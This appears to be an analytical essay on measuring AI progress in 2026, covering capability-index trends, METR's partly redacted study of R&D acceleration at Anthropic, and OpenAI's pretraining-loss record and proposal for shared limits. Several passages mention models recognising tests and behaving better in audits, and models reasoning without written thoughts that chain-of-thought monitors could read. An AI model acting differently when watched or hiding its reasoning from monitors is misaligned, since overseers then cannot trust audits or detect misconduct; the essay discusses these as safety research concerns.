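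In April, some commentators thought they already had a public score for Mythos Preview. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161, 1.5 points above Epoch's frontier trend for that date. Todd says this estimate is probably slightly too high because of Anthropic's early anchoring mistake. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a Ramez Naam chart in which Mythos Preview is not far from the ECI trend, and describes the ECI as a broader measure than METR's.

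But the estimate of 161 comes from converting Anthropic's AECI figures to Epoch's scale, so it is not a separate measurement. A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that Naam's chart uses the same conversion. The conversion helps compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, but it can't show that a broader set of tests gave a more modest result, because the scores still come from Anthropic's index. Fable 5's score in June was the first real public evidence about a model of this class, and it pointed the same way.

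### The November records

If the best score had kept rising by 14 points a year after Fable 5, it would have reached about 168 by 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Epoch scored Fable 5.2 at 174, above the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. Within about a week, Epoch had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found it roughly level with Fable 5.2.

Between June and November the record rose by 11.5 points, or about 27 points a year, nearly twice the old pace. Epoch reported in its newsletter that Fable 5.2 had scored above the earlier trend, though the score was still just inside the 90% range.

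Catching up explains little of this result. Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra in Lee's comparison, but Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 5 points, and 174 is high for the whole field. Luck with a single model is also less likely, because another company's model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached about the same score within days. However, the two results are not fully independent, because both models took many of the same tests and Epoch places them on the scale with the same fit. If the fit stretches the top of the scale, it raises both scores.

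Some evidence suggests that the scale changed. The prediction of 168 uses data from 1 September, before Epoch switched to its Bayesian method. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161.1 in September to 162 in Lee's comparison, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 166 in that comparison to 169 by the time Fable 5.2 was released. The new method moved strong models' scores by only about one point on average, so it probably doesn't explain all of GPT-6 Astra's three-point rise. New test results for that model may explain the rest.

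A rough correction is to assume that GPT-6 Astra stayed at 166 and that Fable 5.2 kept its November lead of 5 points over it. Fable 5.2 would then score 171, which is 3 points above the September trend instead of 6. That would put it between two and three months ahead of the trend instead of about five. This correction may be too large, because a revision might not move every model equally, and new results for GPT-6 Astra would not necessarily affect Fable 5.2. A better comparison would refit the old record-holders and the November models together and draw the trend from those scores.

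The record scores also need not mean that the models can do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That result reflects the models' ability at the time of testing, though, and a model can fall short of a high standard while still improving quickly.

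### Predicting time horizons from the AECI

METR's time horizon offers another outside check, because METR chooses its own tasks. The statistical consultant's forecast in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, made before METR had measured Mythos Preview, was about 40 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. It rests on a straight line between the AECI and the logarithm of the horizon:

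log₂ h = a + b·AECI

Here h is the horizon, and a and b are constants estimated from earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview scored about 4.5 points more than Opus 4.7, and its predicted 50% horizon is 2.1 times as long. Each doubling of the horizon therefore takes about 4 AECI points, close to the 5 ECI points that Epoch found when it launched its index.

The line fits very closely at 50% success, but so would a line through any two measures that climbed steadily as Anthropic released better models. A model that departs from the old trend is a harder test, because the relation might hold for ordinary progress but fail for a jump.

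METR later measured Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at about 16 hours, according to Marcus, which is 1.3 doublings below the prediction. At 4 AECI points per doubling, the shortfall equals a little over 5 points, almost all of Mythos Preview's lead. Taken literally, METR's figure would put the model back near Anthropic's old trend.

Taken literally, the result would make Mythos Preview barely better than Opus 4.6, which has a measured horizon of 14 hours according to Todd. That is hard to believe, because Mythos Preview clearly beat Opus 4.6 on many other tests. METR probably couldn't measure a much longer horizon because it had very few tasks longer than 16 hours. The consultant had warned that METR would probably not report a figure as high as the prediction. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the predicted 40 hours.

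The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph, leaving no way to measure the strongest models. Marcus replied that this was true only at the arbitrary level of 50% success, and that the same tasks left plenty of room to measure models at 80% or 95%.

Marcus is right on that point, and the 80% horizon is the better test of the AECI. The predicted 5.5 hours is well within the range of METR's tasks. Todd, who expected about 6 hours, called the 80% horizon a key result to watch.

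The prediction is also bold, because Todd puts the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at one hour, and reaching 5.5 hours would take about two and a half doublings in two months. Growth from one hour to six would take about eleven months at METR's rate for the 50% horizon in 2024 and 2025, which was one doubling every 4.3 months. Todd, however, described a result of 6 hours as six months of progress in two.

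Starting from that measured hour gives a lower forecast. If Opus 4.6 was on Anthropic's old trend, Mythos Preview scored about 8 AECI points higher than Opus 4.6. That corresponds to roughly two doublings, or an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Without the jump, two months of ordinary progress would have given about an hour and a half. A measured value of 4 to 6 hours would therefore support the AECI, while one below 2 hours would suggest that the model's results on Anthropic's tests overstated its capability. Marcus reports only that METR's 80% graph had the same general shape as the 50% one and much lower values, which is compatible with either result.

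## METR's study of progress inside Anthropic

Epoch AI can score a Claude model only after Anthropic releases it, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic had several stronger models it had not released. METR could include these models because its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November.

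METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also judged that AI caused most of the speedup. Anthropic removed much of the evidence for these conclusions from the public version of the study.

### Access and redactions

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff.

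METR calls its access to data unprecedented. When it reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4 in 2025, it could ask how Anthropic had estimated the model's effective compute but could not check the answer. This time it received the underlying records. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic also shared headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR could therefore compare the rise in the AECI with changes in what went into the models.

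*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. Halfway through the study, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. That check had little to do with the speed of progress, but its removal shows that Anthropic could narrow the study after it had started.

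METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its access to companies in future.

The redactions are the bigger problem for readers. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

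thezvi takes this to mean that the public argument is only the part METR was allowed to make, and that a stronger case lies behind it. That may be right, but METR's own description is more cautious. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

### The 1.9 and the 2

The main public evidence is a slope ratio, the kind of measure Anthropic used for Mythos Preview in April. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR said Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

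The later trend is about 29 index points a year, the figure the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) uses when rereading METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, close to the 13.6 to 15.7 that Anthropic reported in the spring.

METR's broader judgement is that progress has roughly doubled, and it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval assumes that METR chose the right data and method. Other reasonable choices change the answer a lot:

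| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration. METR's conclusion of about 2 therefore depends partly on evidence outside the table, which Anthropic mostly redacted. Most, but not all, of the project's staff came to believe that the pace had about doubled, although METR says a large acceleration would have been surprising beforehand. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a company would probably need a remarkably large increase in its other inputs to double its pace.

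The 1.4 figure is the closest of these estimates to a comparison with the whole field. METR suggests that it may differ from the 1.9 figure because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The first explanation would make 1.9 too high, since part of the apparent speedup would come from underestimating the starting point. The second would make 1.4 less reliable, since benchmarks would overstate the capabilities of other developers' models relative to Anthropic's.

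Epoch's public scores allow a rough check that doesn't use Anthropic's tests. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the best Claude score rose from 130 to 146.9, or about 13 points a year. By June 2026 Fable 5 had raised it to 162.5, a rate of about 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times the earlier rate.

But Sonnet 4.5 was 1.3 points below the trend in Claude's public scores. Measured from the trend line instead of from that model, the speedup is only 1.4, which removes almost half of the acceleration. The public scores support METR on the direction of the change, but the estimate of its size is sensitive to the starting value.

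### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic had already estimated 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model. METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

METR calls the main models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Based on Model 4's timing and high score, dprkay guesses that it belongs to the larger Mythos class. The timing would also fit Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, but that is a guess too.

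The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small. If the earlier trend was 15 points a year, the two ratios correspond to about 26 and 29 points a year, so the lines are about 3 points apart after a year. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos 5 alone was 8 points wide. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also includes 1.7.

The way models are dated could explain some of the difference, as it could for Mythos Preview's lead. If an analysis dated unreleased models by their training and released ones by their launch, the unreleased models would appear to arrive early. At the old pace, a six-week shift in dates would amount to 1.7 points, more than half of the gap between the two lines. The comparison is fair only if every model is dated at the same stage of its development.

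The new internal models matter more for the shape of the trend, because they make it hard to argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. With public models alone, thezvi writes, one could make that argument.

Earlier values of the ratio support this. In April, Anthropic placed the break at Opus 4.5 and got a ratio of 1.86, using only a few months of data from after the break. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump followed by ordinary growth, the ratio should have fallen to about 1.3 or 1.4 by October, but METR found 1.9 with a break at nearly the same date. The index had changed in the meantime and the two calculations are not identical, but the ratio clearly did not fall as it should have after a single jump.

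Progress may still have included a jump. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope, which fitted the data quite well when the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Using AI internally should take a while to affect later models, so dprkay also tried a line that steepens ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a ratio of 1.69. In both versions progress still speeds up, but by noticeably less than a factor of 2.

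dprkay's own hypothesis is that the pace has now roughly doubled but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. With so few models and such wide error bars, METR's graph cannot separate that account from a steady 1.9. dprkay also allows that the pattern may just be noise that happens to match what people expected.

In dprkay's analysis, the recent slope for Opus models alone is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These rates can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that the Opus models are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on outputs from Mythos, though this seems to be only part of the explanation. If dprkay is right, a trend that combines both families includes some catch-up within the company, which would end once the Opus models had closed the gap.

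About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. Both 1.7 and 1.9 are consistent with that lower bound, so the three numbers do not show that the acceleration was growing week by week.

The Opus 5.5 card also contained a preliminary evaluation in which METR (2026) asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days to test the model on five tasks, one of which was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR did not aim to check whether Anthropic had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's own policy.

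### Training compute

METR is confident that the acceleration in Anthropic's progress did not come from faster growth in training compute, which would be an obvious explanation. METR had figures for training compute in many parts of the company's work.

Compute still contributed, but its steady growth was already part of the old trend. Other inputs must therefore have sped up by more than the index did. Suppose that the AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, that a share c of the old growth came from training compute, and that this part continues at the old rate. For the whole to grow R times as fast, the rest must grow x times as fast, where

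c + (1 − c)·x = R, so x = (R − c) / (1 − c)

If R is 1.9 and c is one half, x is 2.8. If compute had supplied 70% of the old growth, x would be 4. A doubling of overall progress could therefore require progress in methods and data to triple or quadruple, which is why METR would have found a doubling surprising. This is also a reason to double-check the 1.9 figure. If the true ratio is 1.4 and c is still one half, x falls to 1.8.

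METR's finding rules out a lasting increase in the growth of training compute, but outsiders cannot see where individual models fall relative to the trend. dprkay still finds a jump at Mythos hard to dismiss, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. Both could be right if Mythos Preview used about as much compute as expected from the trend, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. Training compute would then explain some of the gap between those models, even though its growth did not speed up over the year.

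The finding also doesn't cover other things Anthropic could have spent money on, such as more researchers or more compute for their experiments. dprkay notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes on the causes of the speedup mentioned hiring, and one of the two called it the largest factor.

### How much of it is AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and stresses that this number is very uncertain. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI, so METR estimated the share by combining the trend in the index with interviews, surveys, internal data and what it knew about other causes.

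METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April, which credited human research for the gains behind Mythos Preview, because the cause of the speedup could have changed over the year.

The staff polls gave more dramatic results. By October, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier and three times the figure for Mythos Preview in April. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them in Slack with little effort, and because individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

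We can still check whether a 12-fold gain would fit METR's conclusion. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then raise it from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate, a factor of about 1.7.

In April, Anthropic assumed that doubling the pace of progress would take a 40-fold gain in productivity. On that assumption, a 12-fold gain makes progress 1.6 times as fast. The more generous conversion that Ryan Greenblatt used gives 2.7 times. METR's estimate lies between the two and is close to 1.6, so the polls are consistent with it. But they can't confirm it, because the self-reports may be far off and the two conversions differ so much.

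Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Assistance alone could plausibly take a company from 1 to 1.7, because staff who no longer have to write code or run experiments by hand can try more ideas, even if they still choose which ones.

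At least one insider disagrees about the main cause. dprkay points to a quotation from a researcher, whom METR calls L, who favours an explanation based on a factor other than AI. Anthropic redacted that factor, so readers cannot judge whether L has a good argument. Of METR's main conclusions, the 80% figure is the hardest for outsiders to test.

### Reasons the estimate could be off

Like the public measures, the AECI relies on well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. The AECI could rise twice as fast without an equal speedup in the models' usefulness on messier problems, and METR was unsure how far its result applied to those problems.

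Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy, so the scores of the newest models are the least certain, and those models determine the slope of the later line. A 3-point error in their scores would move the ratio by about 0.2, which is the whole difference between the Haiku card and METR's result.

METR's other worry is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Epoch's public index partly supports this near the end of the period. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Sonnet 4.5 in September, the score rose by only about 5 points, or less than 9 a year. METR's later period begins just after that slow stretch. If Anthropic's normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, its current 29 would be a 1.6-fold speedup. But over the whole period, Claude's public scores grew about as fast as the frontier, so Anthropic was not obviously slower than its competitors.

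METR also gave reasons to expect a higher figure. Some growth rates in the internal data had recently increased again, and AI was taking over more research tasks, which could speed up progress further. Growth in the AECI had also sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects. This last point is in tension with the concern about gradable tasks, though both could be true of different kinds of work.

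METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute over the following 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. That view might change again, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### The August risk report

METR published a second document on the same day. It examined what Anthropic's public August Risk Report, which covered February to July, had said about the speed of the company's research.

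In May, before this study, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the report's use of a small staff survey and argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it.

In its August report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a large majority of the code merged into its production systems and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because models had saturated its best task-based tests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

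The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

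In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but judged that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes this finding.

The criticism seems justified. Anthropic's public statement was not false, since it was consistent with the company's central estimate. But the data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic publicly placed itself below 2 even though its private analysis showed that it might have passed that threshold.

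### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

The factor of 2 matters because the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research is AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

METR's finding that Anthropic made about two years of progress in the past year and the factor in the August report measure different things. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's pace now with its pace before October 2025, whatever caused the change. The August report's factor compares research with AI to research without it. The two would be equal only if AI caused the whole speedup and had contributed nothing in the earlier period.

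METR's central figures put the total speedup right at the threshold and the part due to AI below it, at about 1.7. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, its own factor would be about 2.1 for a total speedup of 3, and 1.2 for a total of 1.3. The speedup could therefore be above or below the threshold, and at the central figures the answer depends on whether the policy counts only AI's contribution.

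METR's formal position is that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the study as the work of colleagues, went further in a statement quoted by thezvi. Cotra's own interpretation, based on METR's report and the policy, was that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

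Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied for the company the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though by an amount that was hard to determine. He did not say in the statement whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

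McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that explaining what drove the speedup would help other developers go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding summary figures such as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which would help outsiders test the conclusion without showing competitors how to reproduce the speedup. Still, a competitor could learn from even a growth rate how much improvement is possible, and McCandlish said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

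McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. The loss curve in Kaplan's post provides some of the data for such an analysis, but a comparison with the threshold requires knowing how much of the progress AI caused, which the curve cannot show.

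## OpenAI's pretraining loss record and its conversion into effective compute

On 22 November 2026, seventeen days after METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic appeared, OpenAI published its pretraining losses. The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by a stronger, unreleased model. OpenAI acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where it stood but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

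### What the record contains

OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed snapshot of company code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki chose this series because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models then stayed near GPT-4's level until the end of 2025. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the unreleased model, according to 机器之心.

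A loss of 0.91, measured in natural logarithms, means that the model assigns the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 40%, compared with 48% at a loss of 0.732. This difference compounds over longer texts, so the unreleased model would assign a typical 100-token passage a probability about 50 million times as high as GPT-4 would.

Pachocki links points on the loss curve to new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step written reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Below a loss of 0.8, the models became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

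Earlier research gives some reason to expect such thresholds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared Transformers of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on other tasks, and some abilities appeared only below a certain loss. But those models shared training text, a tokenizer and an architecture, while OpenAI's record covers four years of changing data and methods. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows lower loss caused them, since the models were also improving in many other ways.

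OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. By contrast, METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, though that guess concerns a different measure.

### The proposal for shared limits

Pachocki published the losses to support a proposal. He expects models to gain more transformative abilities when they reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what those abilities will be. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well by then, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested or trained.

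OpenAI therefore wants developers to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate these models and how to challenge the safety arguments for them before first use.

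How soon OpenAI reaches that window depends on which trend continues. At the rate METR measured after February 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and reach 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and almost two and a half years to reach 0.68.

Pretraining loss has practical advantages as the basis for a limit, because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and it does not saturate as easily as a benchmark. In his reply for Anthropic, Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Because loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

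A limit would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. 机器之心 lists several methods that Kaplan described, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining or letting the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. These two methods don't necessarily weaken the finished model. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by worsening it. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or report false results.

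Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. He compared four Claude models that had gone through the same round of post-training. In automated audits, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audits.

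Kaplan concedes that lower loss also carries a risk, because it lets models do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. He considers heavy reinforcement learning on a capped base model more dangerous, partly because better pretraining also improves the monitoring models.

Lorica highlights another Anthropic objection, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Loss would then stay flat while unused improvements accumulated, and might drop sharply once the limit was lifted. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning but combine it with capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research.

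### From a loss to a compute multiplier

To judge how much progress a fall in loss represents, an analyst can convert it into effective compute by running the scaling law backwards. If two models lie on the same curve, L = E + A·C^(−α), subtracting the floor E from both losses and dividing removes the constant A:

(L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E) = (C₂ / C₁)^α

Solving for the ratio of compute gives

C₂ / C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

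This is how many times as much compute the old method would have needed to reduce the loss from L₁ to L₂.

This example uses a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.80 and an exponent of 0.15. OpenAI has not published an exponent for its code, so 0.15 is an assumption, close to the 0.154 from the earlier study that Gundlach and colleagues cite. With a floor of 0, the ratio of losses is 0.91/0.80, or 1.14, and the multiplier is about 2.4. With a floor of 0.5, the ratio is 0.41/0.30, or 1.37, and the multiplier is about 8. The table adds two other floors and the smaller exponent that Gundlach and colleagues estimated themselves.

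| Assumed floor E | Multiplier if α = 0.15 | Multiplier if α = 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 110 |

The answer depends mostly on the unknown floor, because the floor determines how much loss the developer could still remove. A fall of 0.11 removes 12% of the removable loss if the floor is 0, and 27% if it is 0.5. The record provides only an upper bound for the floor, which must be below the loss of 0.732 that the unreleased model has already reached.

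OpenAI could make the conversion much more reliable without finding the floor. For a small change, the conversion depends on how fast loss falls as compute rises near the present level, which a developer can measure directly. Suppose OpenAI used GPT-4's training method again with ten times the compute. With α at 0.15, the loss would fall from 0.91 to 0.64 if the floor were 0, but only to 0.79 if the floor were 0.5. Outsiders could tell which assumption is closer from the losses of two runs that differ only in scale.

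Even a perfect conversion from loss to effective compute would not show whether the gains came from larger training runs or better methods. A developer can reach the same loss with a large run and an old method or with a smaller run and a better one. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI may have used some of its better methods to make models cheaper. If it did, the loss curve could stay flat despite years of progress in efficiency.

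### How METR reached the sevenfold figure

Cotra and Denain plotted 13 OpenAI models by release date and found that loss has fallen 7.1 times as fast since a breakpoint in February 2026 as before. They showed the unreleased model on the chart but left it out of the fit. The figure depends on how METR fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

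The change is large even at the low end. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 in about a year and a half. At the rate before February 2026, the same fall would have taken more than six years.

A scaling law would normally predict the opposite shape. If g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute, then

yearly fall in loss = α·(L − E)·g

As the loss approaches the floor, L − E shrinks, so steady growth in effective compute produces smaller and smaller falls. Effective compute must therefore have accelerated by even more than the loss did. Taking 0.91 as a typical loss before the breakpoint and 0.82 as a typical loss after it, the speedup in g is

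7.1 × (0.91 − E) / (0.82 − E)

This gives about 8 for a floor of 0, 9 for a floor of 0.5 and 10 for a floor of 0.6. The exponent cancels out, and the choice of floor affects the result much less than it affected the multiplier. The loss record is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up than of how far it advanced.

With α at 0.15 and a floor of 0.5, effective compute grew by a factor of 1.4 a year before February 2026 and 26 a year afterwards. Both rates are strange. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods alone multiplied effective compute by about 2.8 a year. Their estimate is contested, but 1.4 is low for a leading developer that was also buying far more chips.

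The same numbers can be used to test gw's suggestion that OpenAI spent 2026 applying two years of accumulated pretraining research. If effective compute had grown 2.8-fold every year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, then with the same exponent and floor, the loss would have reached 0.73 by November 2026, almost exactly the unreleased model's loss. On these assumptions, OpenAI's base models were well behind this steady trend by late 2025 and then caught up.

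A different floor changes the result, though not always against gw. With a floor of 0, the steady trend is 0.52 and OpenAI would still be far behind. With a floor of 0.6, the trend is 0.78 and both recent models would be ahead. The calculation shows only that catching up could account for the whole fall.

OpenAI's explanation fits this account, because long-term investments in research and compute could well have produced results together. It also fits a lasting increase in the pace, especially if AI keeps contributing more to model design.

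### The same models on the public index

If pretraining loss determined how capable a finished model is, OpenAI's models should have improved little before 2026 and very quickly afterwards. Epoch's index shows nothing like that. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, as do GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, but their ECI scores are far apart:

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | ECI |
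|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 126 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | similar to GPT-4 | 153 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 138 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | similar to GPT-4.5 | 159 |

GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4, which equals nearly two years of progress at the frontier's recent pace, though its base model predicts code hardly any better than GPT-4's. GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4.5. Most of these gains must have come from OpenAI's work after pretraining. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of using more computation at answer time. Epoch AI notes that both grew over the same few months, when models also began to produce long written reasoning.

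Better pretraining still seems to help. GPT-4.5 leads GPT-4 by 12 points, and GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 6. The better base models probably contributed less than these full gaps, because the later model in each comparison also had newer post-training.

OpenAI's index scores also sped up more than a year before its pretraining loss did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, separates the ECI records by company and finds that OpenAI's growth roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI then led the frontier for a while, so the acceleration of the whole frontier was largely its own. But its pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time.

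When the loss began to fall quickly, the index sped up much less. OpenAI's best public score from Epoch AI rose from 147.1 in April 2025 (o3) to 155.1 in December (GPT-5.2 Pro), or about 12 points a year. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 174 in November 2026, so the rate since GPT-5.2 Pro is about 20 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Excluding 3 points that may come from changes to Epoch's scale, the factor is about 1.4. Both figures are far below the factor of four to ten that METR found for loss, and both depend heavily on one recent model.

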